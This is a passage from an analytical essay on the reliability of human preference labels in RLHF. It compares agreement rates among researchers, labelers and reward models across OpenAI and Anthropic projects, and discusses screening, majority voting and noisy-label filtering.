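If the errors in the three rates are independent, the standard error is about 0.24. An author and a labeler would have agreed about 47% of the time if the two groups had exactly the same tendencies, and they agreed 44% of the time. This is consistent with labelers sharing the authors' idea of a happy continuation but making many more random errors. However, the standard error is large enough that the two groups' standards could also have differed moderately.

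The summaries give a different result:

0.173 / √(0.280 × 0.480) = 0.47

Here the standard error is about 0.19. If labelers and authors had leaned the same way, they would have agreed about 52% of the time, 14 points more than the 38% reported in the appendix. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, so random error probably doesn't explain it. Labelers also agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as we would expect if they shared a habit the authors lacked, probably rewarding copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues wanted labelers to apply the authors' notion of quality, so such a habit would be a shared bias, and averaging more labels would not have removed it.

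This conclusion depends on the appendix being right. If the main text is right instead, the labels on the two disputed rows of the table should be swapped, and the ratio becomes 0.49 for sentiment and 0.97 for summaries. The difference in standards would then be in the sentiment task, with little or none in the summaries.

Other evidence in the paper fits the appendix better than the main text. Ziegler and colleagues reported a mismatch between what they wanted and what labelers rewarded in the summarization tasks, where labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by people 96% of the time. They reported no such problem with sentiment. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, also recalled that its labelers gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were fairly poor. The researchers and labelers therefore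 probably had different standards for summaries, whichever set of numbers is correct. The value of 0.47 is much less certain because it is based on 100 queries and two authors, and the main text contradicts the table it comes from.

For the full 2020 training dataset, there is no published rate between researchers. Borrowing the 73% from the one-model subset gives

0.46 / √(0.44 × 0.46) = 1.02

with a standard error of nearly 0.2. The main evaluation gives 1.0 with the same borrowed rate. Researchers might have agreed more or less often on the full dataset than on the subset, but this matters less than it might seem. Even if they had agreed on every comparison, the ratio for the full dataset would be 0.69. Taken at face value, the 2020 rates therefore rule out a divergence as large as 0.47.

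The one-model subset should provide a cleaner test because all three rates come from nearly the same kind of comparison. Its estimated ratio is about 1.3, with a standard error of about 0.16, although the true ratio cannot exceed 1. Labelers and researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, above the 71% maximum implied by the agreement rates within each group.

Sampling error could explain this, though the gap is around two standard errors. The three rates may also come from different comparisons within the subset, with pairs of labelers judging harder ones. Or the labelers whom researchers checked most often may have been better than average. Nothing in the subset suggests that labelers and researchers had different standards, but its ratio isn't reliable enough to show that their standards were identical.

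### What the later projects leave open

Nakano and colleagues reported agreement between labelers and between researchers and labelers, but not between researchers. We can still set a lower limit. If researchers had agreed with each other perfectly, the ratio would be

0.48 / √(0.46 × 1) = 0.71

If they had agreed 80% of the time, it would be about 0.91. Leaving aside sampling error, the published rates are therefore consistent with some difference in standards, but not one as large as the 2019 summaries suggest.

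No such limit is possible for InstructGPT, because agreement among its labelers doesn't show whether they applied the researchers' standard or a different one.

Anthropic's 63% is ambiguous because it measures agreement between labelers and researchers but not within either group. If two labelers also agreed 63% of the time, and so did two researchers, the low rate would reflect inconsistency or near-ties. If agreement within each group was 73%, as in OpenAI's data, it would be 23 points above chance within the groups but only 13 points above chance between them, a ratio of about 0.57, and the groups would have quite different standards. Having a second labeler and a second researcher judge each of the 320 comparisons would have distinguished these cases.

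### What changed between 2019 and 2020

Chance-corrected agreement between researchers on Reddit summaries barely changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between labelers rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Some of this increase came from including easier comparisons, but labeler agreement still rose to 0.37 on pairs from a single model, which are closer to the 2019 setup. Agreement between researchers and labelers rose the most, from 0.17 to 0.46 on the full dataset and 0.54 on the single-model pairs.

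The 2020 project had better models than the earlier one, offered two summaries instead of four, and excluded comparisons where someone was indifferent. Each of these differences could change the agreement rate without any change in the labelers. They should also have affected the researchers, so the researchers' rate works as a rough control. The change in that rate between the two projects has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the 0.09 rise in agreement among labelers on single-model pairs.

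A change in the task is a much less plausible explanation for the growth in agreement between researchers and labelers. That agreement rose by 0.37 on single-model pairs, or by 0.26 if the main text of the 2019 paper is right that it started at 0.28. It would be strange for a change in the task to help labelers match researchers this much without helping researchers match each other. More likely, the labelers themselves had changed because of how Stiennon and colleagues recruited and trained them.

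## How choosing and instructing labelers changed agreement

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company that handled recruitment and quality control. The researchers described each task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers directly and stayed in contact with them throughout the project. This could have raised agreement by making labelers better judges of summaries, or by making them judge more like the researchers.

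### Quality control at a distance

Scale first taught the task to a few labelers it trusted and had them answer many queries. The queries on which several of them agreed became benchmark questions. Scale mixed these with the real queries that freelancers answered, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and filtered out those who did badly.

The benchmark questions were probably among the easiest, because people already agreed on them. The "right" answers were the ones the trusted labelers had chosen, and Scale only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own. A freelancer could therefore pass by picking the summary with the most copied sentences, if that summary was usually also the most accurate or if the trusted labelers took the same shortcut.

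Training the model while labels were still coming in made the problem worse. The researchers aimed to keep at least 1,000 queries waiting for labelers at any time. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues said this arrangement was partly why they failed to catch labelers who checked for copying. Their final model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time.

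### Teaching the researchers' standard

In 2020, the researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, which left more time to check the labels before training on them. They first made many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a handful of labelers, then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labelers did paid practice on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers could stay if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

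The researchers continued to teach the labelers after that. They drew between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool so they could find disagreements and show them to the labelers involved. Labelers could raise hard cases in the chat room or at office hours, and some discussed disagreements with a researcher on video calls. The researchers paid by the hour, which gave labelers less incentive to rush the check for copying. They also dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

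Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, a step meant to make them read more carefully. Someone who has already read the post can fill in missing details without noticing, and so overlook an ambiguous phrase that would confuse someone who hasn't.

The researchers also watched for drift, a gradual change in the criteria that labelers apply. Most batches included comparisons between summaries by Reddit users and summaries by an early model, and labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This check could detect a change during the project, but not a bias that labelers had from the start or picked up in their training.

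### Entrance tests, longer procedures and good writers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidate labelers in four ways. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and on how to rank several responses to the same prompt. They graded the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech for. The researchers looked for 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

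Who passes any such test depends partly on luck. If the test had contained 50 comparisons between two responses, a candidate who agreed with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run would have had a 22% chance of reaching the cutoff. Labelers' agreement on new comparisons is therefore a better guide than their entrance test scores.

Nakano and colleagues gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They then monitored agreement on the shared set of about 100 comparisons. To reduce noise further, they broke each judgment into seven steps, which helps explain why a comparison took ten minutes. Labelers first decided whether the question made sense. They read one answer, rated its sources, and marked how well supported and relevant each claim was. They did the same for the other answer, then compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict.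 For most of the project, labelers could skip everything except the verdict on nine out of ten comparisons.

The instructions also ranked the criteria, with unsupported information first and irrelevant information usually last. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Labelers can judge whether a claim is supported more consistently than whether it is true, but they can agree that a claim is well supported even when the page it cites is wrong.

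Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of ordinary users. They therefore hired new contractors, and gave them much shorter instructions, to compare the model's answers with popular answers from Reddit. They still trusted their main evaluation more, in part because short instructions make it harder to know what criteria people are using.

Anthropic's team reviewed its roughly 20 most prolific workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well would also judge replies well. It did not screen for agreement. The team told labelers that lying isn't helpful but mostly left the standard to them. The labelers' 63% agreement with the researchers fits the idea that screening and teaching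 raise agreement, but it doesn't show how.

### Better judges or like-minded ones

Suppose half the candidates for a labeling job share the researchers' standard and half follow another, such as putting accuracy before coverage. The two standards favor different summaries on 40% of comparisons, and everyone applies their own standard correctly 90% of the time. Two people with the same standard then agree 82% of the time, and two with different standards agree 56% of the time:

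0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.56

Suppose half the candidate labelers share the researchers' standard, and the other half use a standard that favors the opposite response on 40% of comparisons. If the test is long enough, requiring 75% agreement with the researchers keeps the first half and rejects the second. Agreement between two randomly chosen labelers then rises from 69% to 82%, although no labeler has become more careful. Researchers with the other standard would have kept the other half and reported the same 82%, but the labels on that 40% of comparisons would mostly have been reversed.

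Now suppose that everyone shares one standard, but half the candidates are careless and apply it correctly only 58% of the time. They also agree with the researchers 56% of the time, so the same cutoff rejects them. This time, screening has removed bad judges. The people who pass look identical in both cases, and only agreement among the people who fail is different:

| | Two standards | One standard, half careless |
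|---|---|---|
| Passed, with researchers | 82% | 82% |
| Passed, with each other | 82% | 82% |
| Failed, with researchers | 56% | 56% |
| Failed, with each other | 82% | 51% |

None of these projects published agreement rates for the candidates they rejected. The closest available figure is the 77.3% agreement among InstructGPT's unscreened labelers, which suggests that people could agree often without passing a screening test.

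As with screening, it is unclear whether teaching makes labelers more accurate or brings their preferences closer to the researchers'. A labeler who hears why the researchers preferred a summary may learn of an error the labeler had missed, or may learn that the researchers accept small errors in exchange for better coverage. According to the 2020 instructions, labelers would learn to trade one quality against another "through practice and feedback", and much of that feedback consisted of the researchers' own choices.

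At least some of what labelers learned was convention. Stiennon and colleagues told labelers to care less about smooth sentences when rating summaries of news articles than when rating summaries of Reddit posts, because the reference summaries for the news articles had started out as bullet points. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Without any change in the quality of their judgment, a labeler who followed these instructions perfectly might prefer a response that complied with a harmful request when labeling training data, and one that didn't in the final evaluations.

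### What discussion does to agreement

The researchers agreed with one another on between 65% and 80% of comparisons without discussion, and on 95% of the comparisons they discussed in 2020. If those comparisons were otherwise typical, talking settled between 75% and 86% of disagreements.

In some of these conversations, one researcher may have pointed out an error that the other had missed. In others, both may have seen the error but disagreed about how much it mattered until one gave way. Both kinds of conversation end in agreement, so we can't tell from the 95% figure how common each was.

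Having a second pair of researchers discuss the same comparisons separately could help show whether discussion improves the answers or only produces agreement within a pair. If discussion brings out facts that anyone would accept, the two pairs should agree with each other more often than two individuals do. But if each pair settles its disagreements by adopting one member's view at random, its answer is no better than one person's. In that case, if two individuals agree 73% of the time, the two pairs would too.

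### Six pairs of researchers and the same three definitions

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, ran an experiment much like this with ratings of chatbot replies. Six pairs of researchers, all co-authors of the paper, started from the same one-line definitions of three qualities: how appropriate a reply was in context, how much information it conveyed, and how plausibly a human could have written it. Each person rated 50 replies from 1 to 5 without talking to their partner. Each pair then spent 30 minutes comparing ratings and agreeing on rules for hard cases. The pairs aimed for an average Cohen's kappa of 0.7 across the three qualities. The title compares their rules to common law, which develops from precedent and differs between countries.

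Two of the pairs had to rate the same 50 replies repeatedly, in a new order each time, until their agreement reached 0.7, and then do the same with a fresh set. Both pairs succeeded, but their agreement fell when they moved to the fresh replies. Some of what they had settled therefore applied only to replies they had already discussed, which is another reason not to read the 95% as a general level of agreement. They had also learned something more general, because they needed far fewer attempts on the second set. The other four pairs rated new replies every time and never reached 0.7.

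Researchers generally agreed more with their partners than with members of other pairs. Even those who had never spoken to each other agreed fairly well on whether a reply was appropriate, but not on how informative or humanlike it was. The pairs' different rules help explain the disagreement. One pair judged informativeness by how specific a reply was, and another by its length and correctness. Some pairs judged humanlikeness from the reply alone, while others also considered the conversation.

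In one conversation, a speaker complains that the floor is falling apart and tells a doubtful companion to step over and look. The companion replies, "That's what I was thinking." In one pair's guide, this reply gets the lowest score for appropriateness and the highest for humanlikeness, but another pair's guide lists being off-topic as a reason to lower the humanlikeness score.

Such rules could even change which chatbot scored higher for information. Under the fourth pair's rules, replies from OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 4.31 for information and those from a version of Plato-2, another dialogue model, averaged 2.63. Under the sixth pair's rules, GPT-3 averaged 2.56 and Plato-2 averaged 4.18. GPT-3 scored higher for appropriateness under both sets of rules.

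Lee and colleagues then hired crowd workers and screened them for agreement, as OpenAI had done. Each worker needed an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers whose guide they were using. Three people qualified with the first pair's guide and four with the second's. The table shows the kappas between these workers on the main task, which drew on a set of 400 replies. The last column is the attenuation-corrected agreement, which is 1 if the two groups have the same underlying tendencies.

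| | First guide | Second guide | Between guides | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Information | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

If the workers had maintained a kappa of 0.7 with the researchers, we would expect a kappa of roughly 0.5 or more between workers. The actual averages were 0.22 with the first guide and 0.36 with the second. Passing the screening test was therefore a poor predictor of consistency on the full task, probably in part because some workers passed by luck.

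The corrected figures are rough, since they come from only seven workers. They suggest that when workers using different guides disagreed about information, their own inconsistency could explain nearly all of it. On humanlikeness, they disagreed much more than this inconsistency could explain, so the guides probably led them to apply different standards.

Lee and colleagues conclude that raising agreement within a group can make groups diverge. Their evidence better supports a weaker claim, that discussion can raise agreement within a pair without raising its agreement with other pairs. For the four pairs that rated new replies each time, agreement with other pairs on information and humanlikeness was low in every round, and no comparison group rated replies without discussion. The researchers had also deliberately kept the definitions simple so that each pair could develop its own rules.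 OpenAI gave its labelers more guidance.

The problem also occurs outside chatbots. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, an earlier project on rating summaries, in which crowd workers and experts each agreed reasonably well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

### What a high rate certifies

In each OpenAI project, the labelers learned from a single team of researchers, so their agreement is like agreement within one of Lee and colleagues' pairs. A high agreement rate after screening is good evidence that the remaining labelers can reproduce that team's choices on similar comparisons. It is not independent evidence that those choices are right, because people who often chose differently were less likely to get or keep the job. Another team might have started from the same definition of a good summary and taught labelers to balance coverage and accuracy differently.

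Stiennon and colleagues wanted labelers to reproduce the researchers' choices, so learning the researchers' conventions was part of labeling accurately. The rise in agreement since 2019 was therefore a real improvement by the project's standard, whether it came from labelers reading more carefully or learning the researchers' preferences.

Screening labelers for agreement with researchers is harder to defend for a general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were partly training InstructGPT on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about edge cases. Stiennon and colleagues thought that researchers' labels were probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They wanted people from affected groups to help define good behavior and to work as labelers. Screening would tend to remove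 the people whose judgments differ most from the researchers' own.

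## Whether majority votes and filtering improved the labels

Stiennon and colleagues ran the most direct early test of averaging. They took a majority vote of three labelers on part of their training data, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They did not report the number of comparisons or a margin of error.

Given the 73% agreement between researchers, random error spread equally over all comparisons would have raised the rate slightly more, to about 79%. If all the disagreement had come from comparisons that split labelers evenly, the rate would have stayed at 72%.

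The observed 77% is much closer to the first case, and moderate differences in difficulty between comparisons would explain the shortfall. Suppose people divide 74 to 26 on half of the comparisons and 90 to 10 on the other half, and labelers and researchers favor the same answers. Two people then agree 72% of the time, and a vote of three matches a researcher 77% of the time. By the same arithmetic, at most about a fifth of comparisons could have split labelers evenly. This limit is fragile, since it would rise to nearly a third if the true gain was four points instead of five.

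Even a large gain in agreement from voting wouldn't show that the outvoted labelers had made mistakes. Suppose three quarters of labelers and three quarters of researchers always prefer fuller summaries, and the rest always prefer shorter ones. A majority vote of three labelers picks the fuller summary 84% of the time and agrees with a researcher 67% of the time, up from 62.5% for a single labeler. Agreement rises even though nobody has made an error, because voting usually discards the minority's preference. The test also judged labelers against the researchers who had trained them, so it could not detect a bias that both groups shared.

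### Votes, single labelers and reward models

The researchers also compared votes with single labels on summaries written by their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Each vote combined labels from at least three labelers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with a researcher and with a labeler outside the vote, along with the rates for two reward models. Margins are one standard error.

| | With a researcher | With another labeler |
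|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 77.7 ± 2.1% | 68.6 ± 1.7% |
| Vote of three or more | 84.4 ± 3.3% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 72.2 ± 4.5% | 65.8 ± 2.0% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 78.0 ± 3.9% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |

Voting improved agreement with both kinds of judge. If random error were spread equally, a vote of exactly three people would agree with another labeler 74.4% of the time, which is also the observed rate. Some votes included more than three people, so the predicted rate should be a little higher.

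The majority vote's 84.4% agreement with researchers is harder to interpret. Two researchers agreed on only 73% of these comparisons, so even someone who always chose the summary that most researchers favored would match an individual researcher at most 84% of the time. The vote reached this limit, called a noise ceiling, probably partly by luck, since even single labelers matched researchers more often on this subset than the agreement rates within each group should allow.

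The larger reward model did about as well as a single labeler but worse than a majority vote. Most of its training comparisons had only one label, so they gave it no majority vote to learn from.

### Why most comparisons got one label

Stiennon and colleagues preferred to have their labelers judge new comparisons rather than repeat old ones. They found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. With the same number of labels, putting three on each comparison would have left a third as many comparisons. At 1.1 points per doubling, that would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. They did not publish a reward model trained on majority votes, so we don't know whether cleaner labels would have made up for this loss.

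There is a statistical reason to expect single labels to win. Suppose a team wants to learn how much labelers value a summary that includes the poster's question. This value varies between posts with variance t², and each label adds an independent random error with variance s². If the team collects N labels, with k on each post, the variance of its estimate is

variance = (k × t² + s²) / N

For a fixed total of N labels, the error term s²/N is the same however the team distributes them across posts. Three labels on one post average out labelers' mistakes no better than three labels on three posts, and they cover less of the variation between posts. The estimate is therefore most precise when each post gets one label (k = 1).

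A reward model can average out labelers' mistakes because it scores similar summaries with the same parameters. If one labeler misses the poster's question in a summary, the labels from those who notice it in other summaries counteract the error. Stiennon and colleagues also trained on the data only once, which gave the model little chance to memorize individual mistakes. Neither this averaging nor a majority vote removes a bias that labelers repeat across many posts.

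Repeated labels are more useful for testing a model than for training it, since an error in a test label can make a correct prediction look wrong. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four labels per comparison. For training, it uses one of the four, chosen at random to imitate typical practice, and for testing it uses the majority label.

Later work suggests that the best balance between label quantity and quality depends on the budget and the kind of error. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained a model on question-answering tasks with a mixture of correct labels, priced at a notional $1 each, and weak labels from a much smaller model, priced at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024. A small model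 probably makes the same mistakes on similar questions, so buying more of its labels eventually stops helping. Independent mistakes by many people should keep canceling out for longer as labels are added.

Adding more data can also fail to help when that data is poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set produced almost no improvement. But 290,000 comparisons checked using a combination of human and AI judgments were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

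### Why doubtful labels were worth keeping

Stiennon and colleagues tried two ways of filtering their training data. They first set a threshold on each labeler's stated confidence, above which the labeler's choices should agree with researchers 80% of the time on average. Labels below the threshold improved the reward model less than those above it, but removing them made the model worse. Removing the labelers who agreed with researchers least didn't help either. The team had already dismissed the worst performers by then, so this result doesn't rule out harm from careless labelers.

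Unreliable labels can still carry information. If low-confidence labels are right 60% of the time, deleting 100 of them removes 60 correct labels along with 40 wrong ones. Low-confidence labels also tend to come from close comparisons. Without them, a reward model is trained on few examples of summaries that should get similar scores.

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If labelers would choose summary A 80% of the time and a random 30% of their labels get reversed, A's share falls to

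0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The reward model learns a smaller difference in score but still ranks A first. The preference disappears only when half the labels are reversed.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed some of the labels in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's. Reward models mostly kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed, while their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. With 30% reversed, the models retained between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the damage because guessing gets half the answers right. A model that falls from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

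Other experiments also found that accuracy fell gradually as labels got noisier. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary. When Wu (2026) reversed 10% of Anthropic's labels at random in *Aligning to Illusions*, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the reward model lost nearly all its signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest difference did far less damage. People make more mistakes on close pairs but rarely get all of them wrong, so the reversed labels resemble a shared bias more than ordinary uncertainty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a more natural kind of error, in which close pairs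 were the most likely to be mislabeled, but never more than half the time. About a third of its 300,000 labels were wrong, yet results followed nearly the same trend as with perfect labels. The paper suggests that averaging out such noise takes more comparisons.

### Anthropic's crowd and its model

Anthropic's team, by contrast, discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preferences and weighted the rest equally, but published no test of whether this helped. The OpenAI result doesn't show that it hurt, because the two projects used different scales and labelers may have used Anthropic's weakest option mainly to report a tie.

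*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relied on varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" rather than screening labelers for agreement. The researchers hoped this would be about as good a use of money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Anthropic's researchers relabeled roughly 320 comparisons and agreed with the labelers on about 63% of them. The largest reward model, trained only on labelers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often. We would expect this if training had averaged out some individual labelers' errors.

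The improvement was small, however. If all disagreement came from random errors that everyone made equally often, 63% agreement would mean each person picked the better reply about 75% of the time. A model that averaged out all the labelers' errors would then have matched researchers about 75% of the time. The actual model may have been too weak to average out the errors, the replies may often have been nearly equal in quality, or the researchers may have used a different standard. With 320 comparisons, a slight difference could also be due to chance.

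Anthropic's reward model agreed with labelers more often than with researchers. On the summaries in the table above, OpenAI's larger model agreed with researchers 78% of the time and with labelers 71%. If two groups share a standard, a model trained on one group's labels should agree more with whichever group is more consistent. OpenAI's result therefore fits a standard that both groups shared but researchers applied more consistently. Anthropic's result could mean that its labelers had preferences the researchers didn't share, or that the researchers were less consistent because they were judging other people's conversations.

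### Removing or reversing suspect labels

To find individual wrong labels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each in a different random order (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*). For about 25% of comparisons, the ten models on average scored the rejected reply higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on those labels.

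Wang and colleagues then sorted the data by this average score difference and trained new reward models on a tenth of it at a time. Models trained on the lowest 20% did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest groups made those groups useful for training. The language model GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the original labels in the lowest-scoring group of test comparisons, against 96% in the highest.

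This procedure can't distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion. If a quarter of labelers sincerely preferred shorter replies, reward models would learn the majority's preference for longer ones and flag the minority's labels as suspect. A new model trained only on the flagged labels would then fail a test based on the majority's choices, as would a model trained on mistakes. GPT-4's agreement is better evidence of error because it didn't come from the same labels, but GPT-4's judgments are also biased toward some kinds of replies.

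In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested whether reversing suspect labels improved the language model trained on them. They reversed the labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of those in OpenAI's summary data. They then trained language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and had another AI system compare their outputs with the starting model's. For Anthropic's data, the trained model's win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the reversed ones. For OpenAI's data, it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is within the margin of error for 4,000 test cases. OpenAI's more closely supervised labels seem to have needed less correction.

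*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's labels with the preferences of eight outside reward models. 7% of the labels matched none of the models' preferences, and another 19% matched only one to three. In one example, someone asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The labeler chose a reply that advised asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys, but all eight models scored the second reply higher.

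Yeh and colleagues trained a language model on each version of the data and used another reward model to score its replies (higher is better).

| Treatment of Anthropic's labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 5.30 |
| Removed if no outside model agreed | 5.49 |
| Reversed if no outside model agreed | 6.00 |
| Removed if three or fewer agreed | 7.14 |
| Reversed if three or fewer agreed | 7.40 |
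| Lowest 10% removed, using models trained on the same data | 5.80 |
| Lowest 10% reversed, using models trained on the same data | 5.41 |

The researchers' preferred method reversed labels that no outside model supported, removed some doubtful comparisons about harm and kept the rest. It scored 7.32, slightly below the cruder rule of reversing every label that three or fewer models supported. In a separate test on 100 prompts, a version of GPT-4 judged replies from the model trained on the revised labels to be at least as good as those from the model trained on the original labels 77% of the time.

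The evidence for these gains is partly circular. Reward models determined which labels to change, and another reward model measured the improvement, so a higher score may mean that the data now reflects preferences that reward models share. Several of the eight models had been trained on Anthropic's comparisons. A test with new human judges would show whether people also preferred the result.

The number of labels flagged as errors depends on the detection method, so it does not measure how many are wrong. An automatic error detector used in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39% of Anthropic's labels, while the methods of Wang and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues flagged about 25%.

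OpenAI's failure to improve its data by filtering is consistent with the later successes. Stiennon and colleagues removed labels based on who made them or how confident that person felt, so they discarded many correct choices. The later methods used the replies themselves to identify labels that conflicted with a broader pattern. They also worked best on Anthropic's data, where labelers had agreed with researchers less often.

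## Whether preferences carried over to held-out labelers

A reward model trained on the choices of about 40 people may have learned what makes a response better, or only what those 40 people like. If labelers differ only through random errors, which average out in training, the model should predict a new labeler's choices as well as those of an equally careful labeler who supplied training data. If labelers differ in stable ways, it should predict the new labeler's choices less well. Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests of this kind for InstructGPT.

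Neither test could detect a bias that all the labelers shared. If training labelers and held-out labelers both favor long answers, a model that has learned to write long answers will be rated highly by both groups.

### New labelers compare the models

For the first test, the researchers hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors, Upwork and Scale AI. These labelers had produced no training data and took no screening test. They compared each model's responses with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on labeler-written responses. The models responded to requests from customers of earlier InstructGPT models and from customers of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI turned into InstructGPT.

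Ouyang and colleagues reported that the held-out labelers had similar preferences to the training labelers and still judged every InstructGPT model to be much better than GPT-3. They charted the win rates without printing the numbers. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

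This is good evidence that InstructGPT did not merely suit the tastes of the people who trained it. But GPT-3 was easy to beat. In one example the researchers chose as an illustration, someone asked what a list in a short computer program was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options without choosing one, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. People with very different standards would probably all prefer the explanation.

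Two groups of labelers can also produce similar win rates while making different choices. Both could prefer InstructGPT on 85% of comparisons and still disagree on 30% of them, if the 15% on which each group prefers GPT-3 don't overlap.

### Reward models trained on four groups out of five

The second test concerned individual choices. The researchers divided their training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They left out each group in turn, using three random seeds.

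The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in the groups they were trained on and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by labelers in the held-out group. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, so chance is unlikely to explain the 2.8-point gap. The paper's appendix swaps the two figures, but the main text explicitly gives them as reported here.

Ouyang and colleagues called the drop in accuracy from 72.4% to 69.6% a small decrease. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing fell by one eighth, from 22.4 percentage points to 19.6. Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to other labelers from the same pool.

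Random errors wouldn't explain the gap. One group's unusually hard comparisons wouldn't either, since every group contributed to both averages. Memorized answers are also an unlikely cause, because the appendix calls both figures validation accuracies, which implies that the models had not trained on the comparisons behind either figure.

That leaves stable differences between the labelers or between the tasks they worked on. A reward model receives no information about who made each label, so it has to learn one set of scores for everyone. With 40 labelers, four groups would together contain about 32 people, each supplying about 3% of the data on average, so one person's tastes should have had little effect on the scores unless that person labeled an unusually large share.

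Differences in the groups' work could have added to the gap. The instructions changed during the project, and the groups may have worked at different times or on different kinds of requests. A reward model could then learn how one group handled a certain kind of request, which would help it predict that group's later choices but not another group's.

### How accurate a reward model could be

The reward models' 72.4% accuracy is almost identical to the 72.6% agreement rate between training labelers, but the models may still have had room to improve. A predictor's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate between two people, because both people make errors and an ideal predictor makes none of its own.

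The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy a predictor can reach, which it does by always choosing the response that most labelers prefer. When labelers split 80 to 20, for example, the ceiling is 80%, although two randomly chosen labelers agree only 68% of the time.

As before, let u be the labelers' leaning on a comparison, from −1 to 1, and let |u| be its size regardless of direction. Then

- agreement between two labelers = (1 + average of u²) / 2
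- noise ceiling = (1 + average of |u|) / 2

An agreement rate of 72.6% means the average of u² is 0.452. Since |u| is at most 1, u² is at most |u|, so the average of |u| is at least 0.452. It is also at most the square root of 0.452, which is 0.672. The noise ceiling is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%.

The lower value applies if disagreement is concentrated in some of the comparisons. Suppose all labelers choose the same response on 45.2% of comparisons and divide evenly on the other 54.8%. The ideal predictor gets all of the first kind right and half of the second:

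0.452 + 0.548 × 0.5 = 0.726

The higher value applies if disagreement is spread evenly, so that labelers split 83.6 to 16.4 on every comparison. A reward model with 72.4% accuracy could then improve by about 11 points, whereas it would have almost no room to improve under the lower value.

The reward models' accuracy on the left-out group was 69.6%, below even the lowest possible ceiling. If the agreement rate comes from similar comparisons, the models missed some of the preferences labelers shared. More data or a larger model might have helped.

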